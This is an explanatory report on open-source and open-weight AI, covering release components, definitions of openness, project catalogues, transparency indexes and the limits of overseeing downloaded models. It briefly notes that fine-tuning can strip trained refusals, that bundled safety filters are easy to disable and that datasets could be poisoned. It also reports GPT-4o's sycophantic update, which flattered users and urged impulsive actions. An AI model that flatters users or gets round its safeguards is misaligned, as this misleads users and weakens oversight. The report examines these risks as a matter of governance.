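# Gaps in the Open-Source AI Ecosystem and the Oversight of Open-Weight Models

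## What an open AI release contains and who controls it afterwards

Open-source artificial intelligence consists of AI models, datasets, software tools and hardware that anyone may obtain, use, change and share. Sharing models openly predates the commercial AI industry. Researchers released the image-recognition network AlexNet with its learned parameters in 2012, and OpenAI did the same with its first GPT language model in 2018, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* by the software analyst firm RedMonk. Companies later closed many of their models so they could sell access to them. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in 2026, 51% were open in some way. The best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

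Many developers of open AI models publish little more than the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while a few publish everything they used to make the model. When developers withhold the rest, they limit what other people can check, rebuild and repair. They also lose control of whatever they publish, which for capable models raises the question of who, if anyone, can oversee their use.

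### The parts of an AI system

According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, there is now broad agreement that the key elements of an open AI release are training data, code and parameters. In practice, a user also needs evaluations, documentation and hardware.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 GiB, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone who has such a file can run the model privately and alter its behaviour, while everyone else can only send requests to somebody else's copy and cannot look inside it. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*, for example, describes a tool that finds the internal connections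 behind a recurring error and corrects for them, but the tool works only where the weights are available.

Training data is the text, images or other material a model learned from. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that without it, an organisation cannot identify a model's sources, audit them for bias or assess its exposure to copyright claims. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes the data in a few lines, as trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text, weighted towards science, coding and general knowledge, with hazardous biological material filtered out. Readers cannot tell from this description whether a particular book or website was included.

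Training code is the software that prepared the data and ran the training, along with its settings. Someone with the data but not the code would have to guess at thousands of choices, and having the weights would not help much. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training from start to finish.

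Evaluations are the tests a developer ran and the code that scored them. If only the scores are public, outsiders with the weights can run their own tests, but they cannot establish how the developer got its results. Documentation, usually a "model card", describes a model's purpose, training and known limits. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) argues that companies that build on a model also need this information for legal reasons, because they cannot show that they meet the data quality standards in the EU's AI Act without knowing what the data was.

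Running the model also requires software, including a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. OpenAI released the tokenizer and reference code for gpt-oss (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). Weights can be close to useless without such details. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on the download site Hugging Face warns that the model will not work correctly without its special message format.

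An open release doesn't include the hardware needed to run or train the model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 GB. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally. Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, or about 240 years on a single chip, so even someone who had every other component would need a data centre to repeat the training.

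### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API), and the weights stay on servers the provider controls. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights, but not the data or code used to make it. OLMo is fully open, and its developer, the research institute AI2, releases the weights, training data, training code and evaluation method.

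Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, starting with models that no outsider can use. Some closed models are available only through one app, while others let customers adapt them through an API. BLOOM is near the open end. Its developers published its data, code and weights but restricted what people may do with them.

Everyday usage blurs the distinction between open-weight and open-source models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives Kimi as an example of a model that can be both. RedMonk does not consider even the earlier Kimi K2 open source, although that model's licence carried the name of a well-known open-source licence, and it describes the terms for K3 as more restrictive still.

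The most prominent attempt to define open-source AI came in October 2024 from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. *The Open Source AI Definition* requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and that they receive it in the form best suited to modification. That form is the source code for ordinary software, but for a machine-learning system the OSI requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what it calls "data information".

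This last item is the contested one. A developer must describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but does not have to publish all of it. The description must cover every dataset, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and state where to get it. So a model trained on confidential patient records could satisfy the definition without being fully open, because outsiders would get only a description of the records.

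When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo, Pythia and T5 were among those that passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Phi-2 failed because they lacked components or had incompatible legal terms. The OSI treats openness as pass or fail, whereas the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades releases by the components they include.

The main objection to the data rule is that it requires too little. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, argues that without the training sets the public cannot reproduce the process that built the system. He also accuses the OSI of fitting its definition to existing systems, and would have preferred it to publish recommendations while the technology was young. He is less certain what the rule should be. His ideal is public, freely licensed training sets, but he leaves room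 for a compromise that he expects to take a decade to work out.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that training data does not play the role of source code. People who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data, and the volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the training and processing code more important for that purpose. The OSI also argues that laws permitting training on copyrighted or medical data often forbid sharing the data, so a rule requiring its release would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche. With a good enough description of the data, a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

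That answer is decent for modifying a model but weaker for studying it. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on the answers to a test, or on a document that an attacker planted, needs the data itself. The OSI accepts that data matters for study, and that its definition makes full reproduction possible without requiring it. OLMo also complicates the argument about the niche, since the OSI itself says the project develops models trained entirely on open datasets. A stricter rule would therefore leave the category small, though not empty, and would exclude most medical models. The dispute has not moved much. FOSS Force (2025) went back to two early critics about a year later, OpenUK's chief executive Amanda Brock and the OSI co-founder Bruce Perens, and neither had changed their mind.

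### Fine-tuning, hubs and licences

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. AI Central reports that economical methods can adapt a general model to a specialised task within hours on one high-end chip. Fine-tuning can improve a model's note-taking for a clinic, but it can also remove the model's trained refusals. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can stop selling it. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even existing customers can no longer start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

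Most people get open models from a model hub, a website that stores the files along with their documentation and licence. Hugging Face is the largest. Developers also upload their modified versions there, so one release can lead to many others.

A licence sets the terms of use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use and modification, and added a usage policy. Alibaba also used Apache for the 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. It is uncertain how firmly such terms bind anyone, because open-source licences rest on copyright and, as RedMonk notes, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

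### When a developer finds a fault

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early use over the next two days, and on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they did not have to install anything to receive the fix.

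OpenAI's pre-launch tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific launch test for sycophancy. It recognised the scale of the problem by watching the model in use, and a developer can no longer see most of that use once people run a model on their own machines.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it gave up the ability to see how the model is used and to replace one version with another. Its model card acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. That was one reason it tested deliberately corrupted versions before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) also contrasts gpt-oss-120b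 with GPT-4o, and reports that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The comparison concerns OpenAI's powers rather than outcomes, since OpenAI had to repair an actual fault in GPT-4o, while the gpt-oss-120b example shows only what it could not do if it found one.

OpenAI could still publish a corrected model, but as Tse and colleagues observe, the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. It could also ask hubs to take the old files down. Bengio and colleagues think removal from a hub is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can keep a copy or find one posted elsewhere.

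A developer also cannot monitor or ban people who run its model on their own servers. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The company could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. Moonshot cannot see requests sent to a copy of Kimi K3 on a private server. It could release the weights with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues call such external filters trivial for users to disable.

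This contrast is smaller for very large models. Few people can run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters themselves, so many will rent access from a hosting company, which can log requests and close accounts much as Anthropic does. Hosts therefore gain partial control over how the model is used. Their control is limited because a banned customer can try another host, and a well-funded group can buy or rent the hardware to run the model without one.

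The two kinds of release differ most in how they can be withdrawn. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with an extension to 3 April for some business customers (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). It normally promises API developers months of notice but reserves the right to move faster on safety grounds. Governments can also force a withdrawal. The US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Software built on a retired model breaks unless customers move it to another. An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem because nobody can recall the copy. OpenAI has shown no wish to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, and its *gpt-oss-120b* page for developers still presents the model as the company's most powerful open-weight model.

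### The asymmetry of release

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" and treat this as a defining feature of the risk. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the weights of GPT-2, citing worries about spam and offensive output, but published them nine months later. Meta followed its open-weight Llama models with the closed Muse Spark, but the Llama files remain wherever people saved them.

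A developer that delays release can still choose whether to release the weights, though it forgoes whatever benefits an earlier release would have brought. It keeps that choice only while the weights stay secret, because it could no more recall a stolen copy than a downloaded one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

Irreversibility is only one part of the oversight problem, which also includes monitoring and governing. Monitoring means finding out who runs a model, in what modified form and for what purpose. Governing means setting and enforcing conditions on its use through a licence, a hub's rules, a hosting contract or a law. Reversing means repairing or removing copies that already exist. OpenAI could do all three for GPT-4o from one set of servers. With a downloaded model, someone may be able to do one without the others. A licence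 may bind users whom nobody can monitor, and a hub can delete a page without learning who already has the file. A hosting company can monitor and ban its own customers but has no power over copies on other people's machines.

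## Curated catalogues of open-source AI projects

Anyone who wants to monitor or govern open AI components first needs to know which ones exist. A catalogue is a list of open-source AI projects, sorted into categories and sometimes scored. Its compilers hope that a category with few entries will reveal a missing component, but a category can also have few entries because they did not search there or have not finished sorting what they found.

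Current AI, a nonprofit, published version 0.1 of its Open Source AI Gap Map at the start of July 2026. In *Open Source AI Gap Map*, Willison (2026) traces the organisation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, Stanciuc (2026) names France, DeepMind and Salesforce as backers and reports $400 million in committed funding. Current AI hopes funders and developers will use the map to decide what to fund and build, so mistakes in it could misdirect money and work.

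### How Current AI built the Gap Map

Current AI worked in two steps, according to the launch announcement on the research blog beSpacific. Its staff first looked for projects, drawing on experts at the Columbia Convening (a 2024 meeting on openness in AI), the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework and Hugging Face. They found 24,626 projects, ranging from foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers adapt) to inference backends (software that runs trained models).

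The staff then studied a much smaller group in detail and sorted it into 14 categories across three layers. The model layer covers the parts of a model, such as datasets and weights. The product layer covers what users interact with, such as an interface, and the infrastructure layer covers the underlying hardware and basic software.

Each product in this smaller group gets separate scores for openness, capability and adoption, which is useful because each kind of weakness needs a different remedy. A good dataset under a restrictive licence needs better terms, while an open but mediocre tool needs more engineering work. If a category has no product at all, somebody has to build one. Adoption is the hardest to score because outsiders cannot see private use and have to rely on public traces such as downloads.

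Current AI also published the data behind the map on the code-hosting site GitHub, under the permissive MIT licence. Willison counts 1,184 files in YAML, a plain-text format for structured records, along with scripts that helped gather them. He also found a list of 16,185 GitHub repositories that the project tracks. Readers who disagree with a score or category can therefore look up the record and re-sort the data, which they couldn't do with only a published chart.

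### What the counts cover

The map describes 421 products from 228 organisations in depth. They include 266 software tools and libraries (63%), 85 models (20%), 50 datasets (12%) and 20 hardware projects (5%).

Those 421 products are 1.7% of the 24,626 projects. The announcement describes Current AI as having "identified and evaluated" the whole set, but it also places the rest in an uncategorised "long tail" whose projects will have no score until somebody researches them. It gives the size of the long tail as 24,400, but subtracting 421 from 24,626 leaves 24,205. Somebody may have subtracted the 228 organisations instead, which would leave 24,398, but this is a guess. The discrepancy hardly affects how to read the map, since more than 98% of the projects have no score on either figure.

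The number of unsorted projects matters much more. If one of the 14 categories has no strong product among the 421, there may be a suitable one in the long tail. Until Current AI sorts those projects, an empty category is a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish that no suitable product exists. Even the long tail is only a selection of what is available. Hugging Face alone already hosted more than 150,000 models and 20,000 datasets in early 2023, according to *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023).

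The headline totals also count products by type, not by category, so they do not show which of the 14 categories is weakest. Hardware has the fewest products of any type, but it is not necessarily the largest gap.

### When a small count is a gap

A count of 20 hardware projects and 266 software tools does not by itself show that open hardware is scarce, though it may well be, for reasons that include cost. Software is cheap to start, and several teams often write much the same thing, so many of the 266 tools may overlap. Current AI calls the open-source stack "fragmented, duplicative" in the description that appears in The Living Library's *Open Source AI Gap Map*. In hardware, a few good chip designs might be enough if manufacturers made them.

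The number of entries in a catalogue doesn't show how useful they are to developers. A catalogue would count The Pile as one dataset, but Bommasani and colleagues found that EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft, Stanford, Tsinghua and Yandex had all used it to train models. Conversely, a category could list fifty datasets of English text and still have no data for a team that wanted to train a model in Quechua.

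Heavy reliance on one component is also risky, because a fault in The Pile, for example, could affect every model trained on it. A low count may therefore indicate fragility, even without scarcity. The remedy for fragility is a second supplier, even if the first is excellent.

Counts also depend on what the compilers treat as one item. EleutherAI's Pythia is a suite of 16 language models, each with 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A catalogue could record Pythia as one project, 16 models or 2,464 sets of weights. Bommasani and colleagues put the four models that OpenAI introduced as GPT-3 into a single entry because most people treat them as one thing. Grouping models this way makes a catalogue easier to read, but readers can't compare totals from two catalogues without checking how each one groups its entries.

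Current AI also chose not to compare open AI with closed AI, or to "point to where open source AI leads or lags", as quoted by The Living Library. This seems to conflict with the launch announcement, which says the map should eventually show where open-source options lag in adoption, maturity or capability. Perhaps Current AI means lagging behind what a complete open system needs. That standard makes sense for a builder, who needs every part whether or not a closed company has a better one. A part-by-part comparison with closed AI would be difficult anyway. When Bommasani and colleagues catalogued GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, they had to list the size of both models as unknown.

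Even if the best open tool in a category has a high capability score, a company cannot tell from the score whether it would lose anything by giving up a closed product. Mozilla compared the use of open and closed models in a global survey of more than 950 developers. It found that 79% used open models but only 51% had deployed them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, attributed the difference partly to missing infrastructure and immature tooling.

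That explanation is SlashData's interpretation of the answers, and Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI. Still, a list of projects could include dozens of deployment tools without showing that developers struggle to deploy open models. Comparing open models with closed ones also matters for judging danger, because the risk a release adds depends on what people can already do without it.

### The 2024 framework behind the categories

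Current AI took its categories from the framework in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024). The paper followed the Columbia Convening, a February 2024 meeting where Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 researchers, company staff and campaigners to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. Ayah Bdeir, who co-wrote the paper, now leads Current AI.

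The framework has three layers. The model layer, in the middle, is divided into datasets, code and weights, each of which has smaller parts. Datasets, for example, include the large collection used for initial training, examples that teach a model a particular task, comparisons that teach it which answers people prefer, and tests. The product layer above it includes the interface, standing instructions, output settings, interaction guidelines, and telemetry (records of use). The infrastructure layer below it ranges from chips and storage to drivers and compilers. The Gap Map has the same three layers.

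Basdevant and colleagues separated these components from three attributes that any of them can have: documentation, safeguards and licensing. A dataset is a component, for instance, and its licence is an attribute. They treated safeguards as an attribute because they think safety depends on the whole system and its setting. A chatbot developer might add a separate content filter to an open model, and somebody judging the model alone would miss it. A catalogue that sorts projects only by layer will therefore not show missing safeguards as an empty category unless its compilers add a category for safeguards.

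By design, the framework describes the parts of a system and leaves other people to set requirements for how open it must be. It lists 15 possible reasons for openness, including reproducible research, lower costs, competition and independent audits. A person's reason affects what counts as a gap. Studying a model requires its training data, for instance, but adapting it often does not. Someone checking a published test score may need the exact prompts, because small differences in spacing and punctuation can change the result.

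Basdevant and colleagues did not settle which components matter for which use, or the minimum needed to reproduce a model. Current AI therefore inherited a good list of components but no rule for how many are enough. Basdevant and colleagues also observed that some benefits appear only when several resources are open together. A map that scores each product separately may show an open dataset, an open training program and an open model, even though the model's developers used neither the dataset nor the program. This matters because Current AI most wants to know what people still lack for building a completely open AI product.

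Current AI also went further than the framework by adding scores. EleutherAI had already objected to an earlier scoring scheme, arguing that scores can make transparency a goal in itself, when it should serve other goals such as accountability. The objection has some force here too, because a high openness score does not show that anyone has used the openness to find a fault. But funders have to choose what to support, and separate published scores at least let them see the trade-offs.

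The age of the categories is another weakness. Mozilla now argues that the most important layer is the "agentic harness", the software that decides what an AI system can see, remember and do. The product layer in the 2024 diagram has no entry for it, although the accompanying text mentions related software that coordinates a model with other tools. Catalogue makers who start from that diagram have to keep adding categories, or their catalogues will not show shortages in the newest kind of software.

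### Other ways to choose entries

Ecosystem Graphs, which Bommasani and colleagues launched at Stanford in 2023, covers both closed and open products and records which depend on which. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists organisations and the relationships between them. Other catalogues, called "landscapes", are charts of software projects grouped by function. Inclusion in some landscapes depends on a project's GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. A 2020 draft from LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI group, describes 300 stars as an existing requirement for its landscape. The AI Native Landscape's *Methodology & Inclusion Standards* describes a more elaborate system with automatic checks and a health score.

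| Catalogue | What it lists | How an entry gets in | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap Map | 421 products in depth, plus a long unscored list | Current AI finds it through expert work and Hugging Face, then researches it | Current AI |
| Ecosystem Graphs | 262 datasets, models and applications (March 2023) | Bommasani and colleagues judge it socially salient, influential or representative of a wider class | The founding team, with public contributions |
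| AI supply chain dataset | About 9,700 organisations (to October 2026) | Software finds it in web pages about the dealings of 36 model providers | Cen and colleagues, through an automated process |
| AI Native Landscape | 768 software projects (November 2026) | It passes automatic checks and a maintainer's review | Maintainers with no tie to a foundation |
| LF AI & Data landscape | AI software projects | It has at least 300 GitHub stars | LF AI & Data |

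Bommasani and colleagues call their criteria for inclusion "imprecise and subjective". For instance, they might include a music model just so that the catalogue has one. They found entries by hand, using research papers, news stories, press releases and lists of venture capital investments. Anyone can propose an addition or correction, but a vetted maintainer has to approve it, and every fact needs a public source. These checks keep the entries reliable but slow down updates in a field where companies announced more than a dozen products that used GPT-4 in one week of March 2023.

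The links between entries are the best part of the catalogue's design. It launched with 356 links, which show which entries are important, something a count of entries cannot do. For example, many more applications depended on OpenAI's language models than on Anthropic's, although the two companies' models performed similarly on tests. The links also showed the importance of the Pile.

Ecosystem Graphs also distinguishes three kinds of missing information. An annotator writes "unknown" when a fact must exist but nobody has disclosed it, such as the hardware used to train a model. "None" means the annotator looked for something, such as a way to report faults, and could not find it. A blank means nobody has filled in the field, usually for lack of time. Anyone looking for gaps needs these distinctions, because only "none" suggests that something may not exist. Current AI makes a similar distinction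 by leaving unresearched projects unscored instead of giving them zero.

Cen and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Ecosystem Graphs, automated most of the work. Their software searches Google for each of the 36 providers together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", month by month from November 2022. It collects the pages it can open, and a language model extracts the relationships they describe. The result covers more than 13,000 documents and records, for example, that ByteDance gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service, which a list of models would not show.

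The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, mostly because pages had disappeared, and found one with the wrong status. That is a good result for accuracy, though the sample is small. The check did not measure completeness, because it covered only recorded relationships and not those the software had missed.

Star thresholds are simpler still, and anyone can verify them, but stars measure only attention on GitHub. A popular demonstration can collect thousands, while a library that many programs need may have few, and a dataset or chip design may have no GitHub page to star. OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation group that works on software security, generally admits projects with 300 stars to its own landscape if they clearly fit an existing category, and says it is unlikely to create new categories. Fixed categories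 would keep an AI landscape tidy, but they would also make it harder to discover that a whole kind of tool is missing.

The AI Native Landscape is meant to measure the health of projects rather than their popularity. It classifies 93 projects as mature, 383 as growing and 292 as emerging. GitHub stars indirectly affect these levels, although the maintainers state that star counts play no part in them. An overall health score carries the most weight in determining a project's level, and one of the score's four dimensions, impact, includes stars.

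### What the catalogues miss

Language and location affect all of these lists. Cen and colleagues searched in English, with their location set to San Francisco. Their 36 starting companies include six Chinese ones, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, or Z.AI. Either company can still enter the dataset through a page about another organization, but the researchers didn't search for its partnerships directly. They acknowledge that their coverage leans towards the large providers they started from, and that they can add more.

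A later study of Ecosystem Graphs shows how easily readers can mistake such a bias for a fact about the world. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) analysed 418 models from a March 2025 copy of the catalogue. About half came from the United States, and the researchers concluded that large parts of Africa and South America were essentially absent from foundation model development.

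The catalogue is weak evidence that a region has produced nothing. The researchers could not establish where the developers of 79 releases were based, and they acknowledge that their indicators mildly favour well-documented models. A small Brazilian group that published a model with a short description in Portuguese could easily have been missed or had its location recorded as unknown. The concentration in the United States, however, is large enough that it is probably real.

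Private use is hard to catalogue. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "dark matter" for things that must exist but that the public knows essentially nothing about, such as GPT-4's training data. They add that companies do not disclose most of the internal models in their products, and that nobody has a full list of the applications built on a public model. Cen and colleagues likewise cannot see confidential deals.

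Open-weight models make this problem worse. A company that rents a closed model signs a contract and may issue a press release, which Cen and colleagues' software could find. A company that downloads open weights needs no deal with the developer, so there may be no announcement. The supply chain dataset therefore probably understates how many organisations depend on open models, and it will miss volunteer projects that never raised money or formed a partnership. Cen and colleagues also drop any organisation with fewer than three rows from their main analysis, which cuts the number of organisations from about 9,700 to 4,520. This filter removes errors by the language model, but it also removes small organisations, because the software reads each document twice and a group with one relationship in one article will usually have only two rows.

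Catalogues can misinform readers by listing abandoned projects or by removing them. A project keeps its stars after its developers leave, so a landscape with a star threshold may count tools that nobody repairs as part of the available supply. The AI Native Landscape instead removes unmaintained projects and keeps no archive of them. An older ranking on the same website, *AI Project Ranking & Inclusion Criteria*, also excludes archived projects. Removal helps newcomers see what they can safely adopt, but anyone whose software still contains the abandoned code loses a place to learn that its maintainers have left. Keeping the entry with a clear warning would serve both groups.

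Activity measures can also penalise finished work. To count as mature in the AI Native Landscape, a project needs at least 150 contributors, 300 code changes in the past year and one code change in the past 30 days. A small library that does one job well and rarely needs changing cannot qualify, however many systems rely on it.

### Tracing a fault through a catalogue

The links in Ecosystem Graphs could also help with oversight after release. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with the car industry, where a manufacturer that discovers a bad batch of brakes can trace the cars that contain them. When several makes of car develop the same fault, investigators can also work backwards to a shared part. US safety authorities have recalled more than 390 million vehicles since 1966.

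AI has no equivalent system. Bommasani and colleagues ask what would happen if someone discovered that an attacker had planted harmful material in LAION-5B, the image dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. They are not confident that anyone would warn Stable Diffusion's developers, the companies that had built on it or their customers. A catalogue with reliable dependency links would give investigators a list of people to contact, though it would leave out those who had modified copies privately.

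The quality of the links also depends on what developers publish. The Israeli company AI21 described the training data for its Jurassic-1 models in a single sentence, as 300 billion tokens from publicly available resources that partly imitated the data for GPT-3. Bommasani and colleagues could create an entry called "Jurassic-1 training dataset", but they knew almost nothing about the dataset except its size. If one of those public resources later turned out to be contaminated, no one could use the catalogue to find out whether Jurassic-1 was affected.

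## Audits of how well models and datasets are documented

A catalogue can list a dataset while giving users almost no information about it, as with AI21's one-sentence description of its training data. A documentation audit goes further by checking what a developer has published against a fixed list of facts. The auditor chooses the list, marks each item on the evidence found, and combines the marks into a class, a rank or a number. Current AI's Gap Map gives each product a single openness score. Other auditors publish the mark for each item, so readers can see what is missing.

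### Classes, features and indicators

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a model release into 17 components and sorts models into classes. It distinguishes completeness, meaning how many components a developer releases, from openness, meaning whether each component's licence lets anyone use, change and share it.

| Class | Components the developer must release | What users can do with them |
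|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Run, modify and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus training, inference and evaluation code, evaluation data and supporting software | Test the developer's claims and debug the model |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, data-preparation code and intermediate checkpoints | Reproduce the model and study how it changed in training |

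The remaining two components, sample outputs and extra metadata, are optional. To earn a class, a developer must release all the others under suitable open licences. BLOOM, for example, does not qualify because its licence is restrictive. White and colleagues make an exception for training datasets, which may carry any licence or none. A company might therefore have no right to reuse the data behind a Class I model.

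Developers grade themselves by entering their components and licences into a web tool, which works out the class and issues a badge. Anyone can dispute a badge, but no central authority checks it. White and colleagues rely on developers' honesty and on the harm that a false claim would do to a developer's reputation.

At the European Open Source AI Index, outsiders do the grading. A small team of academics and volunteers runs it from Radboud University in the Netherlands. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), argue that openness comes in degrees and has several parts, much like press freedom. They assess 15 features in three groups:

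- **Availability** covers the training code, along with the data and weights for both the base model (the result of the initial training) and the end-user model (the version trained further to follow instructions).
- **Documentation** covers the code, the hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, the model card and a datasheet, which is a structured description of a dataset.
- **Access** covers the licence and the ways of obtaining the model.

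The team marks each feature as open, partly open or closed, and links to its evidence.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies, using one flagship model from each, and includes closed models. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover what happens after release, including usage, monitoring and enforcement of the company's rules.

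Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, and their corrections and additions raised the average score by 9.71 points. A high score therefore partly reflects a company's willingness to answer questions.

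### The newest results

Companies averaged 40.69 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies did worst at disclosing the properties of their training data, averaging 15%. Eight of them disclosed nothing about the data's size, languages or subjects, and gave no outsiders access to it.

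Of the five companies that publish the weights of their flagship models, IBM and AI21 averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Publishing the weights is thus a poor guide to what else a developer will publish.

| Topic | IBM Granite 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Meta Llama 4 | Alibaba Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired data | 100% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Properties of the data | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
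| Computing power | 100% | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Risks | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 100% | 0% | 29% | 0% |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba described their models' design fairly well, which helps people run them. They published much less about where the data came from or what could go wrong.

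The average fell from 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Some companies did become more secretive, but the two averages are a poor measure of how much. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and deliberately made several others harder to satisfy. The mix of companies also changed, and fewer wrote their own reports. Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points. Meta, however, submitted one both times and still lost 29, and AI21 stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

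The European index's August 2026 list ranks about 120 text models. YuLan-Mini, from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, are at the top, with BLOOMZ and OLMo close behind. OpenAI's gpt-oss is near the middle, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 are about two-thirds of the way down, and Qwen is near the bottom. Lumo, an assistant from the European internet company Proton, is last. Dingemanse (2025) points out that Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source but left readers to guess which models it used.

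The two indexes rate IBM differently. Its Granite model is in the lower half of the European list, and AI21's Jamba is lower still. This is more likely because the indexes cover different things than because the European team assessed newer versions of both models. IBM earned many of its Transparency Index points for publishing policies, such as protections for whistleblowers, that the European list does not cover. It also satisfied a training data indicator that requires only that some third party has direct access, which is much less than publishing the data.

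### OLMo and gpt-oss, feature by feature

The European features also distinguish a fully open model from an open-weight one. In the table below, the OLMo column draws on the European Open Source AI Index's notes and AI2's releases. The gpt-oss entries come from applying the same questions to what OpenAI has published, so they are not the index's official marks. The table leaves out packaging and hosted access.

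| Feature | OLMo 3 (32B) | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Base model data | Published | A few lines of description |
| End-user model data | Published | Not published |
| Base model weights | Published | Not published |
| End-user model weights | Published | Published |
| Training code | Published | Not published |
| Code documentation | Thorough | Covers running the model, not training it |
| Hardware | Documented | Total chip-hours and few other details |
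| Preprint | Detailed on data, training and evaluation | Detailed on evaluation, thin on data |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Conference paper (2025) | None found |
| Model card | Yes | Yes |
| Datasheet | Yes | No |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy |

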